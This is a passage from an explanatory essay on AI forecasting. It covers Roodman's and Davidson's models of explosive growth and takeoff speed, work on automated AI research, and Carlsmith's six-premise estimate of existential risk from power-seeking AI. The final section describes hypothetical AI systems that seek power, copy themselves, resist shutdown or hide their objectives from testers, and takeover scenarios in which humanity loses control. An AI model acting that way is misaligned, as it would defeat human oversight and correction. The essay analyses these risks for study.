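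A smooth curve leaves out events such as the Black Death, so Roodman added random shocks, using mathematics that economists had developed to price financial options. Each shock affects all later output. In one of 20 simulated histories, output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it has not done so by 5000 CE. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

He had hoped that the shocks would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Instead, starting from 2019, the fitted model gives a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never explodes. The median year for the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. That range assumes the model has the right form.

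Roodman found some evidence that the break at the industrial revolution was sharper, and recent growth slower, than his model predicts. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated futures. In similar tests for 1870 and 1913, output was above the 90th percentile, and in all four tests since 1990 it was at a low percentile.

An earlier forecast of this kind had failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently in jest, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020. A reader of Roodman's post did not find this puzzling. The reader argued that once people reached some level of income, they stopped having more children as they grew richer, so a model of early growth no longer worked.

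Roodman concluded that standard economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than steady growth, and that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. He thought that if the long-run pattern continues, some sort of economic explosion will happen again, most plausibly because of AI. But he did not predict a boom, let alone infinite output in 2047. When his simulations included natural resources that growth uses up, output soared and then collapsed. He also left open the possibility that technology has a limit and the recent slowdown is permanent.

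### Why growth stopped speeding up

Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is 30% a year, a rate at which world output doubles about every two and a half years. His final probability is for explosive growth that begins before 2100 and lasts more than ten years, long enough for output to rise about fourteenfold.

Davidson first checked how much Roodman's date depended on recent growth. Roodman's model puts growth in 2019 at about 7%, but actual growth averaged about 3.5% over the previous 20 years. In the simple equation, cutting growth from 7% to 3.5% doubles the time until output becomes infinite, from 1/(0.55 × 0.07) = 26 years to 52. Davidson built an alternative that starts from the actual rate and gives more weight to recent data. In the historical record, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average each time output doubled. Starting from 3%, growth would pass 30% after seven doublings,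 which would take 73 years in all, with the first lasting 23 years and the last about three. His model gives a similar median of 2093 for the start of explosive growth, with a 10% chance that it starts by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never does.

This still assumes that whatever made growth accelerate in the past keeps operating. Davidson attributes that acceleration to a feedback loop. When most people were poor, more output meant more food and so more people. More people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. Ideas are especially powerful because any number of people can use the same one at once. If an economy doubles its workers and factories, it can produce twice as much with existing technology. If it also doubles the level of technology, it produces four times as much.

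The loop broke in the richest countries around 1880, when families began having fewer children as their incomes rose. More output then made people richer instead of increasing the population, and growth soon stopped accelerating, as the theory predicts. Davidson therefore agreed that Roodman's curve is a poor guide to growth under present conditions. But he argued that it could become a good guide again if AI systems could replace workers, because an economy can build as many AI systems as it can afford.

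### What changes when labour can be built

A standard production function shows how much difference this would make:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. If α is 0.4, doubling capital with the same workers raises output by only 32%, since 2^0.4 is about 1.32. Each further machine adds less because each machine has fewer workers to use it, so investment alone cannot keep the economy growing.

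Now suppose that robots can do every job for less than a human costs. Investment can then increase L as well as K, and doubling both doubles output. If K counts the robots too, the function becomes Y = A × K. When the economy reinvests a share *s* of its output and a share *d* of its capital wears out each year, it grows at a rate of s × A − d.

If each unit of capital produces a third of a unit of output a year, 25% of output is invested and 5% of capital wears out, the economy grows by 0.25/3 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year, and can keep doing so without more human workers. To grow by 30% a year, it would need technology that made each unit of capital produce 1.4 units a year, about four times as much. Replacing workers therefore isn't enough in this example, and the rest of the acceleration has to come from research. In the growth models Davidson studied, reaching 30% could take a few decades even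 after robots could do every job, though he expected it to take only years.

Robots can also do research, but ideas may be getting harder to find. Economists represent this with a number, φ, that is negative if past discoveries make further ones harder. Bloom and colleagues estimated it at −2.1 from 80 years of American data. In one of Davidson's models, with a constant human population, growth speeds up if:

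β / (1 − α) > 1 − φ

In this version, α and β measure how strongly production and research respond to the inputs that investment can increase. With φ rounded to −2, the right side is 3. If α and β are both 0.4, as they might be when ordinary capital is the only such input, the left side is 0.67 and growth doesn't accelerate. If machines do all the work and only a tenth of the returns depends on fixed inputs such as land, α and β are 0.9. The left side is then 9, so research effort outpaces the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

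The same condition shows how much the conclusion depends on nearly complete automation. If α and β were 0.75, both sides of the condition would equal 3. Growth would not accelerate if inputs that nobody could multiply accounted for more than a quarter of the returns.

Davidson put most weight on models that divide the economy into tasks. He concluded that explosive growth would require AI that greatly sped up the automation of a very wide range of tasks in production, research and the adoption of new technology, though he did not think AI had to match people at everything.

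### How Davidson reached 30%

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at over 10% in the main text. He gets this lower bound by multiplying a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of over a third that it then causes explosive growth. His best guess, given in an appendix, is about 30%.

To reach that figure, he estimated a 45% chance that by 2080 AI could do anything a top human worker could do remotely. He gave an 80% chance that this would tend to produce explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. Multiplying the three gives 27%, and a small chance of explosive growth from other causes adds about one percentage point. He wrote that on a different day he might have put the total as low as 15% or as high as 60%. He gave a higher probability, about 40%, to growth staying near or below the bottom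 of its recent range for the rest of the century.

He based the 45% mostly on Cotra's framework, giving it 70% of the weight but using a less optimistic version than her central one. His 30% is therefore not an independent check on her forecast. The more independent part is his 60% chance of explosive growth if the AI arrives (80% × 75%). Open Philanthropy could have answered its original question even with a much lower figure, because it only needed to know whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss Cotra's forecast.

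Most economists would probably have given a much lower figure. In a survey Christensen published in 2018, experts forecast on average that world output per person would grow by 2.1% a year until 2100. None put even a 10% chance on average growth above 6%. Davidson called this the most compelling evidence against explosive growth from the conventional view. But the experts rated their expertise at only 6 out of 10, and the survey gave them growth data from the 20th century without mentioning the longer record or advanced AI.

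### The long record of steady growth

Past inventions are a reason to doubt that AI would make the economy grow explosively. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, one participant pointed out that electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed the material world while American growth stayed near 2% a year.

Davidson's explanation is that automation has always been partial. Suppose machines make the bread and cheese for a sandwich but a person has to put them together. Faster machines soon stop increasing the number of sandwiches, because the person cannot keep up. If machines can do the last step too, that limit disappears. On this view, a century of partial automation is weak evidence of what full automation would do.

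He also doubted that steady growth was the natural state of an economy. Over the previous 80 years, rich countries had needed an exponentially growing number of researchers to keep output per person growing at a constant rate. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, and so will output. He gave this explanation of recent growth about 75% weight. It makes a slowdown the most likely outcome without advanced AI, but allows for explosive growth with it.

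Nordhaus (2021) looked in American data up to 2014 for signs that information technology was leading towards explosive growth. Five of his seven tests found none, and the other two pointed to a date around 2100. Davidson accepted this as evidence against explosive growth before 2040 but thought it was only weak evidence about the second half of the century.

### What the economists disputed

Davidson's appendix links to reviews by Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Philip Trammell and Ben Garfinkel. Several had already worked on the question. Growiec had published a model in which full automation raises growth far more than partial automation, and Trammell and Korinek had surveyed many models in which AI speeds up growth. Jones, by contrast, had co-written a 2017 paper with Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones that set out the case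 for bottlenecks.

Davidson's own check of the historical evidence suggested that growth had sped up before the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel questioned the evidence in a separate analysis and reached a different conclusion. If growth was slow and steady for thousands of years and then rose only once, Roodman's curve fits the data by accident. Davidson's reply to this kind of view was that anyone who accepts one unexplained jump in growth has little basis for ruling out another.

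In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Benjamin Jones praised the report's balance but called 30% growth "very unlikely". He objected to the argument that because growth had once risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it could do so again. If ancient growth was 0.03%, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase was infinite. History reliably shows only a rise of about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive to the ancient figure and said he would rely on it less. He still thought the ratio was useful against anyone who dismissed 30% out of hand, because an economist in 1600 who counted in percentage points would have wrongly ruled out growth of 3%.

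Jones also pointed out that at this rate, output would double every two and a half years, making people about 1,000 times richer after 25 years. He estimated that American incomes were about 100 times the starvation threshold, so the economy would have to repeat all the gains in human history ten times over in those 25 years.

### Bottlenecks

Much of Jones's case rested on Baumol effects. As an industry becomes more productive, its prices fall and it makes up less of the economy, so growth depends increasingly on whatever is hard to improve. In 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of percent. The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by over 30% a year for decades without speeding up overall economic growth.

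Davidson accepted that a few essential tasks that AI couldn't do could prevent explosive growth, even if AI automated nearly everything else. But he pointed out that such bottlenecks can take a long time to limit growth. If human carers were the only workers AI couldn't replace, output of everything else could grow explosively until care took up most of people's spending.

He also gave Jones an example of large gains without new kinds of goods. Average output per person was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed over $1 million a year. If AI let everyone consume that much within 18 years, output would rise a hundredfold, growing about 30% a year. The example is more convincing for expert advice and personal services, which AI might supply cheaply, than for houses in the most desirable places, which it cannot multiply.

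Jones argued that automating a task doesn't necessarily produce more of what people want from it. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster and may cause congestion. Only a better means of transport would help, and inventing one requires experiments as well as ideas. If an AI needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for someone to build one. Jones also thought machine learning was nowhere near general cognitive ability. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but greater intelligence wouldn't shorten the wait for experiments.

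Jones also expected political resistance. Airlines and pilots would oppose a technology that made planes worthless, and governments already struggle with job losses at ordinary rates of growth. Davidson answered that people would have huge incentives to remove such obstacles, and that only one country would need to do so. Where the law required human professionals, AI might do most of the work and a person approve it. He admitted that he had spent very little time on these bottlenecks, so the 75% chance he gave of avoiding them is one of the least supported numbers in his estimate.

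Physical limits are a weaker objection to a few decades of explosive growth. They rule out the infinite output that the models predict, but Davidson took that prediction as a sign that the models stop applying at some point, and thought they could still be useful before then. Even if technology reached a ceiling, a fully automated economy could keep growing quickly for a time by building more machines. How long depends on how far the ceiling is above present technology, which no growth model can determine.

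### The debate after 2021

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined the question in a 2023 paper, which Epoch AI introduced in *Explosive Growth from AI*. They counted growth as explosive only if output rose more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so a recovery from a slump would not qualify. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks. Open Philanthropy supported their work, so their agreement with Davidson is somewhat less reassuring.

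Epoch's GATE model (2025) combines parts of the problem that Davidson had mostly treated separately. It links spending on computation to better AI, better AI to the automation of tasks, and automation back to output and investment. It also assumes that rapid investment is more expensive, which partly addresses Jones's point that an economy's equipment is hard to replace quickly.

Such models don't specify what the extra output would consist of. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the reports by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu useful thought experiments with limited methods. It cites the historian Ian Morris, who noted that even ordinary growth of 3.5% a year would make the economy about 30 times larger in a century. The world lacks the resources to produce 30 times as much of what it makes now, so that growth would require very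 different goods and technologies.

Economists and AI researchers still disagreed widely in 2026 about how much AI would affect growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares published scenarios. In the most cautious, AI adds about 1.25% to output over a decade, or 0.12% a year. In another, it adds 7% over ten years. In a much faster one, growth climbs steadily from about 2% in 2025 to 18% in 2045, still well below Davidson's threshold. The paper also includes Yudkowsky's expectation that growth would stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. In that scenario, AI transforms the world without explosive growth, so people would get no warning from growth figures.

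## How fast AI could go from useful to fully capable

How much warning people get before AI transforms the world depends partly on how long AI takes to go from being able to do some of the economy's work to being able to do all of it. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how many years would pass between AI being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to readily automate 100%.

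Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, such as a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak. He weighted each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. He says AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to use it within a year of making that a priority. Automating the task also requires enough chips to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone doing it.

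He admitted that starting at 20% was fairly arbitrary. A 5% threshold seemed too low because AI might reach it just by learning to drive, and 50% seemed too high because AI might already be close to transformative by then. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it went to workers, so automating 20% of their tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

This measures what AI could do, which may differ greatly from what people let it do. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's study, calls the first "capabilities takeoff" and the second "impact takeoff". Capabilities takeoff could be fast and impact takeoff slow if, for example, regulators kept AI out of most workplaces for decades. Davidson thought impact takeoff was probably more important, but harder to forecast. A fast takeoff of either kind would leave less time for clear evidence of danger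 to appear, for safety research on AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and for the leading developer's rivals to catch up.

### The gap between 20% and 100%

Like Cotra, Davidson assumed that even 2020 algorithms could have produced the AI he was forecasting, given enough computation. He raised her estimates of the amount needed tenfold, because doing every cognitive task is a higher standard than being transformative. His central value was 10³⁶ FLOP.

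He then estimated how much effective compute it would take to train AI that could perform 20% of tasks. His best guess, based on several weak pieces of evidence, was 10³² FLOP, 10,000 times less than for AI that could perform all of them.

| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of existing AI | Even 10²⁷ FLOP, about 300 times the largest training run so far, would probably not be enough for 20% of tasks | Under 9 |
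| Language models | GPT-3's training used about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2's, and two more improvements of that size might cover the gap | About 5 |
| Brain size | A 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might add 120 | 1 to 2 |
| Workplaces | Jobs are hard to automate in part, so AI may not readily do 20% of tasks until it can do nearly all of them | Smaller |
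| Horizon length | Training on tasks lasting seconds may be enough for 20%, while the rest may require tasks lasting months | Over 5 |

The evidence from brains relies on a single scale of ability, but AI can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another. AI could therefore automate 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest. Davidson considered a gap of anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

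### How fast investment would close it

Like Cotra, Davidson calculated the effective compute in the largest training run from the quality of algorithms, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. Cotra had projected each to grow at a set pace, but Davidson made algorithms and FLOP per dollar depend on research spending, using growth models fitted to past data. In that data, FLOP per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research, and the quality of algorithms doubled about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative spending on algorithm research.

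He also expected investment to speed up at a moment he called "wake-up", when AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks and its economic value became obvious. He assumed that from then on, spending on chip research would grow by about 17% a year and the number of people working on algorithms by 25%, while the world's spending on AI chips would double every three years. He based the figures for chips partly on how fast countries had expanded arms production and military research. The model's best estimate for wake-up was around 2034. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten already called that much too late.

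Developers could also close part of the gap quickly by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for a single training run. If that covered one of the four orders of magnitude and the other trends added 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the remaining three would take seven and a half years, which Davidson rounded to eight. A more careful simulation that included delays in turning money into progress gave about 12 years.

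### How AI would speed up AI research

Those figures don't include any help from AI. To account for it, Davidson divided research into tasks. If AI does half of them, the human researchers can move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. Research then goes twice as fast, provided AI keeps up on its half. Running many more AI systems speeds up research further, but the tasks people still do limit the overall pace. Under Davidson's best guess for how strong that limit is, automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies the pace of research by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks would therefore make research two to eight times as fast.

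A simplified calculation shows how this shortens the time AI takes to go from useful to fully capable. Suppose effective compute would otherwise grow tenfold every two years, and each tenfold increase automates another 20% of tasks. The table uses the smaller speed-up and holds it constant within each step.

| Part of the gap | Tasks already automated | Speed-up | Years without AI's help | Years with it |
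|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tenfold increase | 20% | 1.25 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Second | 40% | 1.67 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Third | 60% | 2.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Fourth | 80% | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| **Whole gap** | | | **8** | **4** |

With the larger speed-up, AI goes from useful to fully capable in 1.6 years. Both estimates are too short in one respect, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has three such loops. AI improves algorithms, improves chips, and raises world output, which provides more money for training. The model also limits how much AI can achieve without more equipment, which in work on algorithms means the computing power researchers need for experiments. With his best-guess inputs, the loops cut the takeoff from 12 years to about five.

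### The results

Epoch AI programmed the model, ran the simulations and built a website where readers can enter their own inputs. In 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs, the median takeoff was 2.9 years. This is shorter than five years partly because the simulations leave out impossible combinations, such as AGI that is easy to train but very far from existing AI. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work. If it is, AI would already be speeding up its own development by the time it could do 20% of the tasks in other work.

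Davidson then adjusted the results by judgment.

| Chance that takeoff is at least this fast | Simulations | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

Davidson raised his probability of a very short takeoff because progress might come in a jump. He gave about a 6% chance to a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. He also raised his probability of a long takeoff, because the model leaves out delays in gathering data and putting AI to work.

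The most important input was the amount of compute needed to train AGI, which he had taken from Cotra. When the median requirement was 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years. If AGI is fairly easy to train, the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI must be small, and developers can still use many more of the world's chips.

Davidson expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than another year. Astral Codex Ten quotes his rough calculation. If 20,000 good researchers double the quality of algorithms every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If doubling is 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, it takes 4 million researcher-years. A developer that had just trained AGI with 10³² FLOP over four months could run 100 million copies on a tenth of its chips. Dividing the work among those copies gives two weeks for the next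 doubling, though Davidson put it at about a month. The calculation assumes that all 100 million copies can do useful research at the same time.

Davidson's model gave a median year of 2043 for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks, compared with 2053 for transformative AI in Cotra's model. The real difference is larger than ten years, because Davidson's model forecasts a harder milestone. He attributed about six years of the difference to AI's help with research and the economy, and about two to faster growth in spending. He also allowed developers to make up for a smaller training run by giving the AI longer to think. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a mathematics problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the AI model 30 times larger.

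### What critics found in the model

One critic read the program's code to explain some odd behaviour. If new evidence raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, while the requirement for 20% of tasks stays at 10³², wake-up arrives about two and a half years earlier, even though the evidence doesn't concern easier tasks. This happens because the code calculates every threshold below 20% from the size of the gap between 20% and 100%, so widening the gap lowers those thresholds. The requirement for 5% of tasks falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP to 3 × 10²⁹. When the critic rewrote the code to keep the lower thresholds fixed, takeoff in this example lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

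Davidson argued in defence that if the harder tasks are close together in difficulty, the easier ones probably are too. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but it leads to the wrong answer when someone has learned something only about the hardest tasks.

The same critic disputed one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner. In the model, this happens because a wider gap lets AI start helping with research earlier. But whatever slows takeoff in reality may also reduce that help. For instance, if AI is hard to fit into people's work, it will be hard to fit into research too. The critic changed several inputs together to represent this and got a slower takeoff and later AGI. Davidson's conclusion therefore holds only when the gap widens and everything else stays the same.

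Another reviewer, who presented his findings to Davidson, accepted the feedback loops but gave five reasons to expect later dates:

- Text written by AI could degrade the data that developers train on, and copyright lawsuits could restrict it.
- Models of the 2020 type might never reason abstractly well enough for jobs where mistakes are dangerous.
- Automation might raise world output by less than Davidson assumed, leaving less money to invest.
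- Extra researchers might add less than he assumed, because they duplicate one another's work.
- A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could set chip production back by about 20 months.

The fourth argument alone moved the best-guess date for full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter objected that the argument applies poorly to AI that makes each existing researcher faster, since the number of researchers stays the same. Davidson thought the review made many good points, but replied that synthetic data might relieve a data shortage and that investment could grow as a share of output even if output did not grow.

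Later developments have weakened the second argument the most. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Davidson co-wrote, reports that the best AI systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. The paper treats data as a serious limit in some fields. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, however, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research has some of the same advantage, while progress in biology often depends on slow and expensive experiments.

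Davidson conceded that the model does not include firms' reasons for investing. It assumes that spending accelerates after wake-up, an assumption he called "hacky". If AI companies could not keep enough of the value they created, they might be unable to raise money for much larger training runs, which would slow takeoff.

The history of games is also evidence for a slower takeoff. In chess, draughts and Go, AI took decades to cross the range of human ability. Davidson suggested that progress was slow because investment grew less and AI did not help with the research. He also pointed out that professional players, the relevant group for automating jobs, span a much narrower range of ability than all players do. He still considered the tension between this history and his forecast important enough to need more research.

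### Later work on automated AI research

After 2023, Davidson focused on the feedback loop in which AI improves algorithms. This loop can run fastest because developers can use a better algorithm immediately, while a better chip may need a new factory. In 2025, he and Daniel Eth published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* through Forethought. They compared how fast AI software was improving with how fast the research effort behind it was growing, and found software was probably improving faster.

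Once AI does all the research, making algorithms twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the doubled workforce produces more than one further doubling of software quality, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Using average values, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

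Those estimates are very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values below 1. The estimates also come from years when computation was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to better algorithms may have depended on more chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training.

A shortage of computation for experiments could stop the loop even if *r* is high. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) showed that whether it does depends on how easily researchers' thinking can replace computation. If thinking is a poor substitute, then with a fixed stock of chips, total research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if discoveries made later ones so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could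 have caused an explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data rule out an explosion from software alone if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to, since researchers can already learn some things about large models from very small ones.

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the standard practice of using models of past growth to predict whether the feedback loop will lead to explosive growth. Economists have tested these models on growth of a few percent a year. The models may not apply to a workforce that grows a hundredfold in months, since some problems have to be solved one after another.

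Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, pointed out that most models treat improvement as continuous, although each round takes a certain time, which he calls the generation time. Suppose the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many rounds then fit into four years, and the model's output becomes infinite. If no round can take less than, say, three months, only five fit into those four years, and at most four fit into each year after that. Capabilities can still grow faster than exponentially, because each round may bring a larger gain than the last, but they cannot become infinite in a finite time.

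Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum, after which the explosive phase would probably end. Long training runs could well set that minimum, since they can take three months or more. Developers may be able to avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model instead of retraining it from scratch. Ord's argument therefore counts against the most extreme growth curves, but much less against Davidson's forecast of a few years, which does not depend on infinite growth.

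Davidson also returned to the wider economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), written with Halperin and colleagues. The paper combines two feedback loops. In the first, advances in one field of research speed up work in others. In the second, higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that resist automation did not prevent this if the automation of other tasks advanced fast enough.

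By September 2026 there was some direct evidence about the loop. Chan and colleagues report that in August, AI completed 26% of the research and development work at the AI company Anthropic with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. They judged that the resulting productivity gains were not yet large enough to sustain an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

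## Estimating the risk from power-seeking AI

The forecasts of timelines and takeoff did not estimate how dangerous advanced AI would be. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined one danger, that AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and humanity would permanently lose control of its future. He divided the argument into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get a risk of about 5% by 2070. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the premises were true.

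The estimate leaves out other dangers, such as people using AI to take power for themselves. Carlsmith focused on power-seeking because an AI system trying to keep its power might copy itself or resist being shut down. Most technological accidents, such as radioactive contamination, are passive, even when they are hard to clean up.

### The systems in question

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties:

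- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of how the world works.
- **Strategic awareness.** Their model of the world is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

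AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, makes plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it writes the plan to further some objective. Carlsmith did not require a system to match people at everything, so a system can qualify without being an AGI.

The last two properties matter because of an idea called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any objective, so agents with very different objectives may all have a reason to seek them. An AI system can act on that reason only if it makes plans and understands what power would let it do.

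### The six premises

Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
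| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith spent little time on the first premise, and his 65% estimate for it drew on expert opinion and Open Philanthropy's other investigations. Cotra's model gave a probability of over 65% for transformative AI by 2070, so an error in her forecast could also affect his.

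He gave the second premise 80% because planning and strategic awareness seemed necessary, or at least very helpful, for many of the jobs people want AI to do. Training might also produce these abilities whether or not developers wanted them. The remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do the same work without planning in this sense.

The third premise is a comparison, so it could be false even if safe systems were hard to build. Developers select systems that perform well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives that result. Carlsmith therefore expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, and people can monitor it and limit its abilities. He also expected testing to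 reveal many dangerous systems before deployment, unless the systems hid their objectives. He assigned the premise a probability of 40%.

If the first three premises are true, developers are probably building dangerous systems that are tempting to use. Carlsmith expected the less responsible developers to deploy them and others to follow for fear of falling behind, so he gave the fourth premise a 65% probability. He went no higher mainly because smaller failures would probably come first and serve as warnings, and because everyone involved would want to avoid a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

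Even a disaster of that size would fall far short of ending human control, and people might still respond in time, especially if takeoff were slow. Carlsmith still gave the fifth premise 40%, because a world that had let such a disaster happen would be in serious trouble. The sixth would be false if the AI systems that took over created a good future. He had not thought about this much, but doubted that intelligent systems would adopt good objectives just because they were right.

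Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't fit every premise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. Their agreement only modestly supports the estimate, because any bias built into the six-step format would affect both men.

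### Why Carlsmith doubled his estimate

Carlsmith soon decided that 5% was too low, and in May 2022 he added a note to the report putting his estimate above 10%. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) explains the change. He had given a 65% chance that the systems would be possible by 2070, so his total of 5% implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they were possible by then. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised that he would be more worried than that.

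The note gives no new figures for the individual premises. If the first stayed at 65%, a total above 10% implies a chance of catastrophe above 15% once such systems are possible.

Carlsmith had more than doubled his estimate in about a year, and he was not sure that new evidence justified the change. Someone whose probabilities are consistent should never think their estimate is more than 50% likely to double, because the average of their possible future estimates has to equal the present one. He wrote that the evidence might have been unusually worrying, but that he might also just have been wrong the first time.

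### Whether six steps are too many

Yudkowsky, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, called the report a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy". The fallacy is to split a claim into many steps and give each a moderate probability, without allowing for how much more likely the later steps become if the earlier ones are true.

The error can be large. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong. Each has a 20% chance of going wrong in a careful world and an 80% chance in a careless one. Averaged over both worlds, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first thing goes wrong, the world is probably careless, so the chance of the second rises to 68%. If that goes wrong too, the chance of the third rises to 76%. The correct chance of catastrophe is 26%, more than twice as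 high.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the same objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain tend to give each step about 50%, so the total is close to 1 in 2ⁿ for *n* steps, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the results for six steps (about 1.6%) and three steps (12.5%). Soares also gave his own quick estimates for the six premises.

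| Premise | Carlsmith | First five raised by 10 points | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 50% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| **Total** | **5%** | **12%** | **69%** |

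Adding 10 percentage points to Carlsmith's probability for each of the first five premises more than doubles his overall estimate, and adding 20 points raises it to about 25%. Soares's overall estimate is about 13 times Carlsmith's. Their differences on the third and fifth premises multiply the estimate by about 5, and their differences on the other four multiply it by about 2.5.

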